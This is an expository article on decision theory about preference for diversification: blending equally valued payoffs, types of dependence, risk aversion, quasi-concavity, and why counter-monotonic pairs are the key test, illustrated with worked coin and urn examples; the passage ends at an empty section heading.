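# Preference for Diversification: When Combining Equally Valued Risks Is Preferred, and Why Counter-Monotonic Risks Are the Test

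## Payoffs, equal value and dependence

In decision theory, a person or decision rule has a preference for diversification if, whenever two uncertain payoffs rank equally, holding part of each ranks at least as high as holding either one alone. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, suggest that Daniel Bernoulli may have been the first to recognize the economic benefit of diversification, in 1738, and credit Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory with giving it its first mathematical foundations in finance.

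Suppose there are two bets on one toss of a fair coin. The heads bet pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, and the tails bet pays 100 on tails and nothing on heads. Somebody who cares only about sums of money and their chances has no reason to favour either bet, since each gives an even chance of 100. A person who holds half of each bet receives 50 for certain, because however the coin lands, one half share pays 50 and the other pays nothing.

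Whether 50 for certain is better than either bet depends on what the bets are worth to the person. A cautious person might be just as happy with 40 in cash as with the heads bet. Decision theorists call that 40 the bet's certainty equivalent, and the gap between it and the bet's expected value (here 50 − 40 = 10) the risk premium. The tails bet is also worth 40 to this person, so combining the bets is a gain of 10. A keen gambler might value each bet at 60, and so also find them equally good, but would lose 10 by combining them. So in this case only the cautious person's choices fit a preference for diversification.

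A state is one way the uncertainty can turn out, here heads or tails. A payoff, written X or Y, assigns an amount of money to each state. X ~ Y means that the decision maker is indifferent between X and Y, so the two are equally valued. Equally valued payoffs can differ in risk. The cautious person values the heads bet and 40 in cash equally, though only the bet is risky. A blend of X and Y is the payoff λX + (1−λ)Y, with λ between 0 and 1, calculated separately in each state. For example, half the heads bet together with half of the 40 in cash pays 70 on heads and 20 on tails. A person with a preference for diversification must find this blend at least as good as 40 in cash. Whether the cautious person does is much less obvious than it was for two bets that cancel.

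### A blend is not a lottery over payoffs

Suppose that instead of taking half of each bet, the person tosses a second coin to decide which bet to hold. Each bet is chosen with probability ½ and wins with probability ½, so the overall chance of 100 is ½·½ + ½·½ = ½. The person faces the same even chance of 100 or nothing as with either bet alone, whereas the blend pays 50 in both states.

Mixtures of payoffs and mixtures of probabilities are easy to confuse because authors write both as αx + (1−α)y. The formula averages money state by state when x and y are payoffs, and averages probabilities when they are lotteries, that is, lists of prizes with their probabilities. Much of decision theory uses the second reading, and a theory depends a good deal on which reading it uses. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, derived a new theory by taking a condition that expected utility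 theory places on mixtures of probabilities and applying it to "direct mixing of payments" instead.

But tossing a coin to choose a bet can sometimes be useful. Suppose an urn holds balls of a single colour, either red or black, and nobody knows which colour or how likely each is. One bet pays 100 on red and another pays 100 on black. A person who dislikes unknown chances may well value tossing a coin to choose between them, because the toss guarantees an even chance of 100 whatever the urn contains. Holding half of each bet guarantees 50. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, call the taste for the toss a preference for randomization and the taste for the blend a preference for diversification. They describe randomizing as trading unknown chances for known ones, and diversifying as securing wealth.

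### How two payoffs move together

The heads bet and the tails bet blend so well because one pays exactly when the other does not. Blending two copies of the heads bet would just give the heads bet again. The effect of a blend therefore depends on how the two payoffs vary together across states. Four kinds of pair matter most.

- A pair is comonotonic if the two payoffs never move in opposite directions: for any two states s and t, (X(s) − X(t))·(Y(s) − Y(t)) ≥ 0.
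- A pair is counter-monotonic if the two payoffs never move in the same direction, so that the same product is never positive. Equivalently, X and −Y are comonotonic. Some authors write "antimonotonic" or "anticomonotonic" for this.
- A pair is independent if learning what one payoff turned out to be leaves the chances for the other as they were.
- A pair is exchangeable if swapping the two payoffs leaves their joint probabilities unchanged, so that "X pays 100 and Y pays 0" is exactly as likely as "X pays 0 and Y pays 100", and likewise for every other combination.

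Two tosses of a fair coin give four equally likely states, enough to compare three of these pairs. X pays 100 if the first toss is heads and nothing otherwise. The table combines X with three partners, each of which also has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing.

| Payoff | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 100 if the first toss is heads | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
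| Comonotonic partner: the same bet again | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half X, half comonotonic partner | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent partner: 100 if the second toss is heads | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Half X, half independent partner | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Counter-monotonic partner: 100 if the first toss is tails | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Half X, half counter-monotonic partner | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

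All three blends have an expected value of 50. The chance of getting nothing is one half for the comonotonic blend, one quarter for the independent blend and zero for the counter-monotonic blend. The standard deviations, in the same order, are 50, about 35 and 0.

This ordering holds beyond the coin example. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) reviews the general result that, when the distribution of each payoff is fixed, the sum is most variable if the pair is comonotonic and least variable if it is counter-monotonic. This is true for every measure of variability that averages a convex function of the sum, meaning a function whose graph bends upwards, such as the square. The result rests on two limits found by Wassily Hoeffding and Maurice Fréchet. If X is at or below some level with probability p, and Y is at or below some level with probability q, then the probability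 that both are low together is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least the larger of p + q − 1 and zero. For two even-chance bets, the probability that both pay nothing must therefore lie between 0 and ½. It is 0 for the counter-monotonic pair in the table and ½ for the comonotonic pair.

Rearranging the table also shows this. In the state "heads, heads", X and the independent partner both pay 100, so their sum is 200. In "tails, tails", both pay 0, so their sum is 0. Exchanging the partner's payments between these two states makes both sums 100. Because the states are equally likely, the partner still has an even chance of paying 100. This single exchange turns the independent partner into the counter-monotonic one. In any table of equally likely states, each such exchange brings two sums closer together without changing their total, and no more exchanges are possible exactly when no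 state has both payoffs higher than they are in another state.

Comonotonic payoffs need not be identical. Suppose that on one coin toss X pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, while Y pays 60 on heads and 20 on tails. Half of each pays 80 on heads, the average of the two best outcomes, and 10 on tails, the average of the two worst. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the general rule that every quantile of a comonotonic blend is the weighted average of the same quantiles of its parts, so a good outcome in one part never offsets a bad outcome in another.

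Counter-monotonic payoffs also don't have to cancel completely. Over three equally likely states, let X pay 0, 50 and 100 and let Y pay 90, 10 and 0. Y falls as X rises, but half of each pays 45, 30 and 50, which still varies. A house and a fire insurance policy on it are a familiar example. The policy pays when fire reduces the house's value, but whether it makes up the whole loss depends on the cover.

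Exchangeability is looser than the other three kinds of dependence, but it requires the two payoffs to have the same distribution. He and colleagues point out that two payoffs with the same distribution are exchangeable if they are comonotonic, independent or counter-monotonic, so all three pairs in the table qualify. An exchangeable pair need not be any of the three. Suppose that over three equally likely states X pays 0, 50 and 100 while Y pays 50, 0 and 100. Swapping them only relabels the first two states, so the pair is exchangeable, yet the payoffs move in opposite directions between the first two states and together between the first and the third. Two payoffs can also have the same distribution without being exchangeable. If Y instead pays 50, 100 and 0, "X pays 0 and Y pays 50" has probability one third, but "X pays 50 and Y pays 0" never happens.

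A sure amount is the same in every outcome, so it is both comonotonic and counter-monotonic with every other payoff, as Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024) note in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*. The blend of the heads bet with 40 in cash therefore belongs to both classes.

### Expected utility, payoffs and losses

The standard theory of how people should rank risky payoffs is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s. A person assigns a utility u(x) to each amount of money x and ranks payoffs by their average utility, weighting each state by its probability. Suppose u(x) is the square root of x. The heads bet then has expected utility ½·10 + ½·0 = 5, which is also the utility of 25 in cash, so its certainty equivalent is 25. Half of each bet pays 50 for certain and has a utility of about 7.1, so it is better than the heads bet. With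 u(x) = x², the heads bet is worth about 71 in cash, so the same blend is worse. The square root favors the blend because it is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Compared with a certain 50, the bet therefore loses more utility in the bad state than it gains in the good one.

Probabilities enter this calculation only as weights in an average, so an expected utility maximizer who values X and Y equally is indifferent to tossing a coin between them, whatever the shape of u. Any gain such a person makes from a blend therefore cannot come from randomizing. Other theories do not require this indifference, some because they give events weights that need not add up as probabilities do.

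Insurers and bank regulators usually work with losses instead of payoffs. A payoff X is a loss of −X. A risk measure ρ gives a larger number to a worse position, so it ranks X at least as high as Y when ρ(−X) ≤ ρ(−Y). Changing the sign of both payoffs leaves a comonotonic pair comonotonic and a counter-monotonic pair counter-monotonic, because the two minus signs cancel in the product that defines each property. However, inequalities between values reverse and "concave" becomes "convex", so results are easy to misread when moving between the two literatures. Below, X and Y are payoffs, where more is better, unless a passage explicitly switches to losses.

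### Weak and strong risk aversion

Risk aversion comes in two strengths. A person is weakly risk averse if, for every payoff, they find receiving its expected value for sure at least as good as the payoff itself. The cautious person who values the heads bet at 40 meets this condition for that bet, but the gambler who values it at 60 does not.

Strong risk aversion also covers choices between risky payoffs. Suppose P pays 40 or 60 with equal chances. Replacing the 60 with a fair coin toss for 20 or 100, which is worth 60 on average, gives a riskier payoff, Q. Q pays 40 with probability ½, 20 with probability ¼ and 100 with probability ¼, so its expected value is 20 + 5 + 25 = 50, the same as P's. Q is a mean-preserving spread of P, and a person is strongly risk averse if they find every payoff at least as good as any mean-preserving spread of it. Strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion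 because every payoff is a mean-preserving spread of its own expected value. The reverse does not follow from the definitions. For example, someone who values P at 45 and Q at 48 prefers 50 in cash to either, which is consistent with weak risk aversion, but also prefers Q to P, which violates strong risk aversion.

Spread in this sense comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), *Increasing Risk*. They proved that three descriptions of "riskier, with the same mean" are equivalent: moving probability from the middle of a distribution to its tails, adding noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome, and being worse for everyone with a concave utility function. Higher variance alone does not make a payoff riskier in this sense. For example, a payoff R of 45 with probability 9/10 and 95 with probability 1/10 has a mean of 50 and a variance of 225, compared with a variance of 100 for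 P. But R never pays less than 45, while P often pays 40, so a risk-averse person who mainly fears bad outcomes can reasonably prefer R.

Under expected utility, weak and strong risk aversion are equivalent, since both hold exactly when u is concave. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, surveyed notions of risk aversion and showed that this equivalence is special to expected utility.

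Dekel (1989), in *Asset Demands Without the Independence Axiom*, proved that drawing lots between payoffs always produces a mean-preserving spread of the corresponding blend. In each state, the blend pays the weighted average of X and Y, while the draw pays one or the other with the same average, so the draw is the blend plus noise. With the two coin bets, the blend pays 50 for certain and the draw gives an even chance of 100 or nothing. A strongly risk-averse person therefore ranks the blend at least as high as the draw. If the person also maximizes expected utility, a draw between equally valued payoffs is worth exactly as much as each payoff, so the blend is at least as good as either. Without expected utility, the person may rank the draw below both payoffs, and then the blend can fall below them too.

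## Stating the preference for diversification

Under Dekel's definition, a decision maker has a preference for diversification if, for any number of equally valued payoffs X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, every blend α₁X₁ + … + αₙXₙ is at least as good as X₁, where the weights α₁, …, αₙ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The definition allows indifference, so somebody who ranks payoffs by expected value alone meets it, although blending equally valued payoffs never makes this person better off. Many economists had required the blend to be strictly better, and Dekel notes that his results carry over to that requirement.

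Two other conditions, the pair condition and convexity, are just as common. The pair condition is the same requirement for just two payoffs, X ~ Y. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) credits it to 1989 papers by David Schmeidler and by Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler. Assa and Zimper (2017) point out in *Preferences over all random variables* that the axiom in those papers concerned payoffs that are lotteries, so it averaged probabilities in each state rather than money. Convexity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, then every blend of X and Y is at least as good as Y, so the two payoffs need not be equally valued.

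### When the definitions agree

Convexity implies the many-payoff condition. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are equally valued, and W is a blend of X₁ and X₂. By convexity, W is at least as good as X₃, and by convexity again, so is any blend of W and X₃. Repeating the second step adds a fourth payoff, and so on. The pair condition alone isn't enough for the second step, because it covers only equally valued payoffs, and W may be strictly better than X₃.

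The reverse implication, from the pair condition to convexity, needs further assumptions. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati (2005), in *From Sure to Strong Diversification*, prove it for preferences that are complete (the person can rank any two payoffs), transitive and continuous (small changes in a payoff cause no jump in its ranking). The proof is by contradiction. Suppose X is strictly better than Y, but some blend B of the two is worse than Y. The straight line from B to X starts at a payoff worse than Y and ends at one better than Y, so by continuity some payoff Z on the line is exactly as good as Y. B lies between Y and Z, so it is a blend of two equally valued payoffs. The pair condition then requires B to be at least as good as Y, which contradicts the assumption that B is worse.

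Without continuity, a preference can satisfy the pair condition and the many-payoff condition but violate convexity. Suppose a person ranks bets on a coin toss by their better outcome, breaks ties by the worse outcome, and breaks any remaining tie in favour of the bet that pays more on heads. This person never values two different payoffs equally, so both conditions hold trivially. Yet the person ranks the heads bet above the tails bet and 50 for certain below both, which violates convexity.

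The proof needs completeness because it treats any payoff that is not at least as good as Y as worse than Y. He and colleagues do without completeness, partly to include a version of Markowitz's rule that ranks X at least as high as Y only if X has at least as high a mean and no higher a variance. That rule leaves many pairs unranked. They therefore start from the pair condition and treat convexity as slightly stronger. Under a third assumption, monotonicity, a payoff that is at least as large as another in every state is at least as good. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati and De Giorgi and Mahmoud all include monotonicity when they state the result, but the argument above doesn't use it.

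### Quasi-concavity and concavity

Preference for diversification is stated for equally valued payoffs because a blend of unequally valued payoffs can be worse than the better of the two. For example, half of 40 in cash plus half of 10 is 25, which is worse than 40 for anyone who prefers more money to less. When the two payoffs are equally valued, any change in value comes from combining them.

A bet on a coin toss can be drawn as a point in a plane, with the payoff on heads along one axis and the payoff on tails along the other. Equally valued bets form an indifference curve, and the blends of two bets lie on the line segment between them. A preference for diversification means that the segment between any two points on an indifference curve never passes through bets worse than those on the curve. This restricts the shape of each curve but not the spacing between curves.

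Suppose that a function V represents the preference, so that better payoffs get higher numbers. Convexity then becomes

V(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ min{V(X), V(Y)},

and a function with this property is quasi-concave. Concavity asks for more:

V(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ λV(X) + (1−λ)V(Y).

The difference matters because many functions produce the same ranking. For example, the expected value and its square rank non-negative payoffs identically, but only the expected value is concave. Under the square, sure payoffs of 0 and 100 score 0 and 10,000, while their half-and-half blend scores 2,500, which is below the average of 5,000. Some convex preferences have no concave representation, as De Giorgi and Mahmoud note.

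The two properties do coincide if V is measured in money and adding a sure amount c to a payoff always raises its value by c, so that V(X + c) = V(X) + c. Writers on risk measures call this cash-additivity. Let V(X) = a and V(Y) = b. Then X − a and Y − b both have value 0, so they are equally valued whatever a and b are. By the pair condition,

V(λ(X − a) + (1−λ)(Y − b)) ≥ 0.

The payoff inside V is the blend of X and Y minus the sure amount λa + (1−λ)b. By cash-additivity, we can move that amount outside V, which gives V(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ λa + (1−λ)b. This is concavity, and the proof does not require continuity.

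Cash-additivity assumes that a sure future amount has a fixed value today, so it fails when interest rates are uncertain, as *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity* (2021) explains. Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli proposed a weaker condition, under which adding a sure amount c raises the value by at most c. In *Risk Measures* (2008, journal version 2011), Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues argued that under this weaker condition the diversification principle amounts only to quasi-concavity (quasi-convexity, for losses).

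Suppose a person values money due in a year at 80 percent of its expected amount up to 100, plus 90 percent of any expected amount above 100. Payoffs with expected amounts of 0 and 200 are worth 0 and 170 today. An equal blend of the two has an expected amount of 100 and is worth 80, which is less than their average value of 85, so the valuation is not concave. But the person still ranks payoffs by expected amount, so no blend is worse than both of its parts. The proof above fails at its first step because subtracting 170 from the payoff worth 170 leaves an expected amount of 30, which is worth 24, not 0.

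Farkas and Smirnow (2016), in *Intrinsic risk measures*, state the principle using a benchmark Z. If X and Y are each no riskier than Z, then no blend of them is riskier than Z. Taking Z to be the riskier of X and Y gives quasi-convexity. The benchmark could also be a regulator's limit. Suppose a regulator accepts any position that loses money with probability at most 5 percent, and two loans each lose money with probability 4 percent, but never together. Each loan is acceptable, but a portfolio made up of half of each loses money with probability 8 percent and is not, so this limit violates the principle.

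### Restricted versions

The full property covers every set of equally valued payoffs, and several authors have studied versions that cover only some of them. Tallon and Chateauneuf (2002) introduced sure diversification and comonotone diversification in *Diversification, convex preferences and non-empty core in the Choquet expected utility model*, and Chateauneuf and Lakhnati added strong diversification. Each version requires the blend to be at least as good as its parts.

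| Version | Payoffs it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sure diversification | Any number of equally valued payoffs, when the blend is certain | Half the heads bet and half the tails bet pays 50 |
| Uncertainty reduction | A payoff and an equally valued sure amount | Half the heads bet and half of its 40 cash value pays 70 or 20 |
| Comonotone diversification | Two equally valued comonotonic payoffs | For square-root utility: 100 on heads and 0 on tails, with 36 on heads and 16 on tails |
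| Strong diversification | Two payoffs with the same distribution | Half of each of two bets on separate tosses pays 100, 50 or 0 |

The most important version of preference for diversification for testing applies only to counter-monotonic pairs. It includes uncertainty reduction, because a sure amount is counter-monotonic with every payoff.

Whether sure diversification holds can depend on how many payoffs are combined. Yaari's dual theory values a bet that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, at x·g(p), where the weight g(p) rises from 0 to 1 as p does. Suppose g(p) + g(1−p) = 1 for every p, with g(1/3) = 0.4 and g(2/3) = 0.6. Three tickets each pay 90 in a different one of three equally likely states. Each ticket is worth 36, but holding a third of each ticket pays 30 for certain, so sure diversification fails.

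This failure never appears when only two payoffs are blended. For instance, a payoff of 60 whenever the first ticket pays nothing is also worth 36. Blending 40 percent of the ticket with 60 percent of the other payoff removes all the risk and pays exactly 36. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati report the general result that, in Yaari's theory, sure diversification with any number of payoffs requires g(p) ≤ p for every p, while the two-payoff version requires only g(p) + g(1−p) ≤ 1.

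Uncertainty reduction can fail even for a strongly risk-averse person, although replacing part of a risky payoff with cash reduces the risk. He and colleagues give the example of somebody who values a payoff at its mean minus the fourth root of its variance. A bet that pays 1 or 3 with equal chances has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so it is worth the same as 1 in cash. A blend of half the bet and half the cash pays 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of ¼. The fourth root of ¼ is about 0.71, so the blend is worth only about 0.79. Halving the stake halves the expected gain over cash but removes less than a third of the penalty for risk.

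Comonotone diversification excludes hedging, but it can still bring a gain when utility is concave. With square-root utility, both payoffs in the table have an expected utility of 5. A blend of half of each pays 68 on heads and 8 on tails, for an expected utility of about 5.5. The blend is better because, in each state, the utility of the average amount exceeds the average of the two utilities. Yaari's theory has no such curvature, so a blend of equally valued comonotonic payoffs is always exactly as good as its parts.

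Despite its name, strong diversification is weaker than the many-payoff condition. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati proved that it is equivalent to strong risk aversion, and they also constructed a preference that satisfies it without being convex. In their example, a person values a payoff by its average utility, using a concave utility function, plus a bonus that depends only on the payoff's mean. Two payoffs with the same distribution have the same mean, so blending them does not change the bonus and cannot lower average utility.

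When payoffs have different means, a blend of two equally valued payoffs can be worse than either. Let X pay 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and let Y pay 2 on heads and 1 on tails. Let utility be 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 at the amounts 0, 1, 2 and 4, with straight lines in between. Average utility is then 1 for X and 1.25 for Y. Suppose the bonus grows by 0.125 per unit of mean up to 1.9 and by 2 per unit after that. X has a mean of 2 and Y has a mean of 1.5, so the bonus is 0.25 higher for X and the two are equally valued. A blend of 80 percent X and 20 percent Y has an average utility of 1.05 and a mean of 1.9. Compared with X, it gains 0.05 in utility and loses 0.2 in bonus, so its value is 0.15 lower.

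### Common misreadings

The phrase "quasi-concave preference" is ambiguous because V can be quasi-concave over payoffs or over probability distributions. Only quasi-concavity over payoffs is a preference for diversification. The gambler with utility x², for example, has preferences that are quasi-concave over distributions but dislikes blending the heads bet with the tails bet. Dekel constructed the opposite case, in which a person accepts every blend of equally valued payoffs but sometimes finds a random draw between two of them worse than either.

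A person can have a preference for diversification without a taste for holding many assets. Take the heads bet, the tails bet and a third bet that pays 100 if a second toss lands heads. A third of each pays about 33 or 67. Half of the heads bet with half of the tails bet pays 50 for certain, which every risk-averse person finds at least as good. A preference for diversification requires the three-way blend to be at least as good as a single bet, but the blend need not be as good as the two-way one. The preference does not favour equal shares either, and *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (2016) treats the taste for equal shares as a separate preference.

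*Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty* (Liu and Liu, 2026) shows that if spreading weights more evenly must never increase risk, whatever the assets, then a risk measure has to give every asset the same risk. For any assets X and Y, a portfolio entirely in X and one entirely in Y have equally concentrated weights, so neither may be riskier than the other. If the requirement applies only to assets with the same mean, the measure can depend only on the mean.

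Liu and Liu then weaken the requirement so that the more evenly spread portfolio need only be no riskier than the riskiest way of assigning the original weights to the assets. With two assets, for example, a 60/40 portfolio must be no riskier than the riskier of 80/20 and 20/80. They prove that this condition is equivalent to quasi-convexity. The example suggests why, because the 60/40 portfolio is a blend of the other two.

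Submodularity is easier to confuse with diversification, because the two go together for some familiar risk measures. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Submodular Risk Measures*, separate them. For losses X and Y, where more is worse, let X∨Y be the larger loss in each state and X∧Y the smaller. A risk measure ρ is submodular if

ρ(X∨Y) + ρ(X∧Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Wang and Yu interpret submodularity as a reward for flattening risks. Let X be a loss of 100 on heads and Y a loss of 100 on tails. Then X∨Y is a certain loss of 100 and X∧Y is no loss, so submodularity compares two certain positions with two risky ones and never averages X and Y.

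Suppose ρ is the expected square root of the loss. Each risky loss scores 5, while the two certain positions score 10 and 0, so submodularity holds with equality. The same equality holds for the expected value of any function of the loss, because in each state X∨Y and X∧Y are the same two numbers as X and Y. But combining half of X with half of Y gives a certain loss of 50, which scores about 7.1, making it riskier under ρ than X or Y alone.

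A risk measure can also be quasi-convex without being submodular. Let ρ be the square of the expected loss, which is quasi-convex and ranks non-negative losses just as the expected loss does. The two risky losses score 2,500 each, while the certain positions score 10,000 and 0, so submodularity fails. Submodularity therefore depends on the numbers a measure assigns as well as on its ranking. Wang and Yu show that if a submodular risk measure is cash-additive and never assigns a larger loss a lower risk, it is convex and so respects diversification, though a convex one need not be submodular.

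### Which payoffs the preference covers

A preference for diversification also depends on the set of payoffs over which it must hold. Assa and Zimper proved that no complete preference over all random variables can be both continuous and convex, except in trivial cases such as indifference between everything. Their result assumes that the state space can be divided into events of arbitrarily small probability. Continuity here means continuity in probability, so a payoff's ranking does not jump when the payoff changes noticeably only on an event of very small probability.

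To prove this, suppose a person finds 100 in cash strictly better than 50 in cash. Divide the states into n equally likely events, and let the payoff Yᵢ be 100 everywhere except on event i, where it is 100 − 1,000,100·n. For large n this loss is very unlikely, so by continuity every Yᵢ is better than 50 in cash. Exactly one of the n payoffs takes this loss in each state, so an equal blend of them pays 100 − 1,000,100 = −1,000,000 in every state. By convexity, losing a million for certain is at least as good as receiving 50. The same construction works for any other payoff, so nothing can be worse than 50 in cash. If the preference is also transitive, the pair condition conflicts with continuity in the same way.

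Dekel's payoffs all lie between 0 and 1, which blocks the construction because its losses grow with n. He and colleagues allow any bounded payoff but measure the distance between two payoffs by the largest gap in any state. By that measure Yᵢ moves further from 100 as n grows, so continuity no longer applies to it. The construction also fails on the wider domain of payoffs with a finite expected value, where distance is the average absolute gap, because that gap stays at 1,000,100 however large n is.

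Anyone who ranks all random variables has to give up continuity or convexity. Ranking X at least as high as Y only when X pays at least as much in almost every state is continuous and convex, but it leaves most pairs unranked. Value-at-Risk, the loss that a position exceeds with at most a given probability, is complete and continuous but not convex. Assa and Zimper illustrate this with two independent losses that have infinite means, each exceeding x with probability 1/√x for x of 1 or more. At a probability of 10 percent, each loss has a Value-at-Risk of 100, while a position made up of half of each has a Value-at-Risk of almost 200.

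## Why perfectly offsetting payoffs are the critical test

Nobody can check a preference for diversification on every pair of equally valued payoffs, because there are infinitely many pairs. However, Principi and colleagues proved that in several classical settings, if the preference holds for counter-monotonic pairs, it holds for all pairs. In those settings, experimenters testing the condition and philosophers defending it can concentrate on counter-monotonic pairs.

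### Building a test pair

A test pair must be counter-monotonic and equally valued. Bets on events that cannot both happen are always counter-monotonic. Suppose somebody draws a ball from an urn of red, black and green balls. X pays 100 if the ball is red, Y pays some prize if it is black, and each pays nothing otherwise. If the colour changes from red to black, X's payoff falls and Y's rises. If it changes from green to red or black, only one payoff changes. So X and Y never move in the same direction.

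To make X and Y equally valued, the experimenter can adjust the prize on black until the person is indifferent between them. This takes several questions, and a mistake in the answers carries over to the test. For example, if Y is worth less to the person than X, they may prefer X to the blend for that reason alone.

When the probabilities are known, the experimenter can skip this step by giving both payoffs the same distribution. Anyone who cares only about amounts of money and their chances then values the two equally. In the simplest version, an event A has probability ½, and the payoffs are "x if A, y if not" and "y if A, x if not".

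Quantiles extend the idea to any distribution. Let Q(t) be the smallest amount x such that the payoff is at most x with probability at least t, and let U be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then Q(U) has the same distribution as the original payoff, and so does Q(1−U), because 1−U is also uniform. As U rises, Q(U) never falls and Q(1−U) never rises, so the pair is counter-monotonic.

For example, four equally likely tickets can represent U when the payoff is 0 with probability ½, 20 with probability ¼ and 100 with probability ¼.

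| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(U) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Q(1−U) | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The blend has a mean of 30, like its parts, but pays between 10 and 50 instead of between 0 and 100. The main proof by He and colleagues builds on this construction.

The same construction works for payoffs X and Y with different distributions. Pairing X's quantile at U with Y's quantile at 1−U gives the pair that *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform of the sum* (2025) defines as the counter-monotonic modification of (X, Y). The new payoffs keep the distributions of X and Y but need not be equally valued, so the experimenter has to ask again whether the participant is indifferent between them.

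Three payoffs are harder to make counter-monotonic than two. Over three states, let X pay 0, 50 and 100 and let Y pay 100, 50 and 0. A third payoff that never moves in the same direction as X can't rise from one state to the next. If it also never moves in the same direction as Y, it can't fall either, so it must be a sure amount. Some groups of three are pairwise counter-monotonic, such as bets on red, black and green. But *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) notes that the components of such a group, unlike those of a comonotonic group, are not in general functions of their sum. Tests of diversification therefore usually involve only pairs.

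### Hedging and leverage

Two payoffs can hedge each other, so that a good outcome in one makes up for a bad outcome in the other, or leverage each other, so that good outcomes add to good ones and bad outcomes to bad ones. Principi and colleagues describe comonotonic pairs as having the most leverage and the least hedging, and counter-monotonic pairs as the reverse.

The bets on two coin tosses show how this affects value. X pays 100 if the first toss is heads. The table gives the cash value of half of X plus half of another even-chance bet on 100, using the earlier square-root and squared utilities.

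| Other half | Utility √x | Utility x² |
|---|---|---|
| The same bet again (comonotonic) | 25 | 71 |
| A bet on the second toss (independent) | 36 | 61 |
| A bet on tails on the first toss (counter-monotonic) | 50 | 50 |

The cautious person gains 25 from the counter-monotonic blend, and the gambler loses about 21. The independent blend affects both of them less, and the comonotonic blend changes nothing for either. Under expected utility, everyone with a concave utility values the counter-monotonic blend most and everyone with a convex utility values it least, because it varies least.

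A dislike of diversification should therefore show up most strongly on counter-monotonic pairs. But for the same reason, a cautious person accepts blends of these pairs most readily, and it isn't obvious that someone who accepts them will also accept blends that hedge less. That depends on which theory describes the person's choices.

### When combining payoffs changes nothing

The simplest case is a rule V that gives each payoff a value and is neutral towards combining counter-monotonic payoffs, in the sense that

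V(X + Y) = V(X) + V(Y)

whenever X and Y are counter-monotonic. Expected value has this property for all pairs. Principi and colleagues proved that any rule with this property for counter-monotonic pairs has it for all pairs, at least when there are finitely many states. The proof takes three steps.

1. A payoff of 0 is counter-monotonic with itself, so V(0) = V(0) + V(0), and V(0) must be 0. Any payoff X is counter-monotonic with −X, so V(X) + V(−X) = V(0) = 0. Hence V(−X) = −V(X).

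2. Suppose that X and Y are comonotonic. Then X + Y goes up and down with Y, so X + Y and −Y are counter-monotonic. Their sum is X, which gives V(X) = V(X + Y) + V(−Y) = V(X + Y) − V(Y). So V is also additive for comonotonic pairs.

3. Let X and Y be any payoffs. Number the states and split X into a part X↑ that never falls from one state to the next and a part X↓ that never rises. Split Y in the same way. X↑ + Y↑ never falls and X↓ + Y↓ never rises, so these two sums are counter-monotonic and V(X + Y) = V(X↑ + Y↑) + V(X↓ + Y↓). Each sum consists of two comonotonic parts, so step 2 breaks V(X + Y) into V(X↑) + V(Y↑) + V(X↓) + V(Y↓). Finally, X↑ and X↓ are counter-monotonic, so their values add up to V(X), and likewise for Y.

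For example, suppose X pays 0, 100 and 30 in three states. X↑ accumulates the increases from state to state and pays 0, 100 and 100, while X↓ accumulates the decreases and pays 0, 0 and −70. If Y pays 50, 20 and 80, then Y↑ pays 50, 50 and 110 and Y↓ pays 0, −30 and −30. The rising parts add up to 50, 150 and 210, and the falling parts to 0, −30 and −100. Their sum is 50, 120 and 110, which equals X + Y.

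An additive rule V must value 2X at twice V(X), a third of X at a third of V(X), and likewise for every rational multiple. To extend this to all real multiples, and to infinitely many states, Principi and colleagues assume either that V is continuous or that a payoff never has a lower value than another if it pays at least as much in every state. They leave open whether the equivalence holds for infinitely many states without such an assumption.

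If V is linear, its value for a payoff over finitely many states is a weighted sum of the amounts, where each state's weight is the value of receiving 1 in that state and nothing elsewhere. The weights cannot be negative if higher payoffs never get lower values, and they add up to 1 if a sure payment of 1 is worth 1. Under these conditions, V is an expected value under some set of probabilities. Principi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for blends, that if V(λX + (1−λ)Y) = λV(X) + (1−λ)V(Y) holds for counter-monotonic pairs, it holds for all pairs.

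He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from indifference alone, without assuming that the values of payoffs can be added. They consider a continuous preference that depends only on amounts and their probabilities. If a person with such a preference is indifferent to blending any two counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution, that person values every payoff at its mean.

Indifference to blending implies less when the payoffs are independent. Suppose a person ranks payoffs by their best possible outcome. Two independent payoffs always have some chance of both coming out at or near their best, so the best outcome of the blend is the average of the two best outcomes, and the person is indifferent to blending equally valued independent payoffs. But this person is far from risk neutral, and prefers the heads bet to half the heads bet and half the tails bet.

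### Why comonotonic pairs leave more freedom

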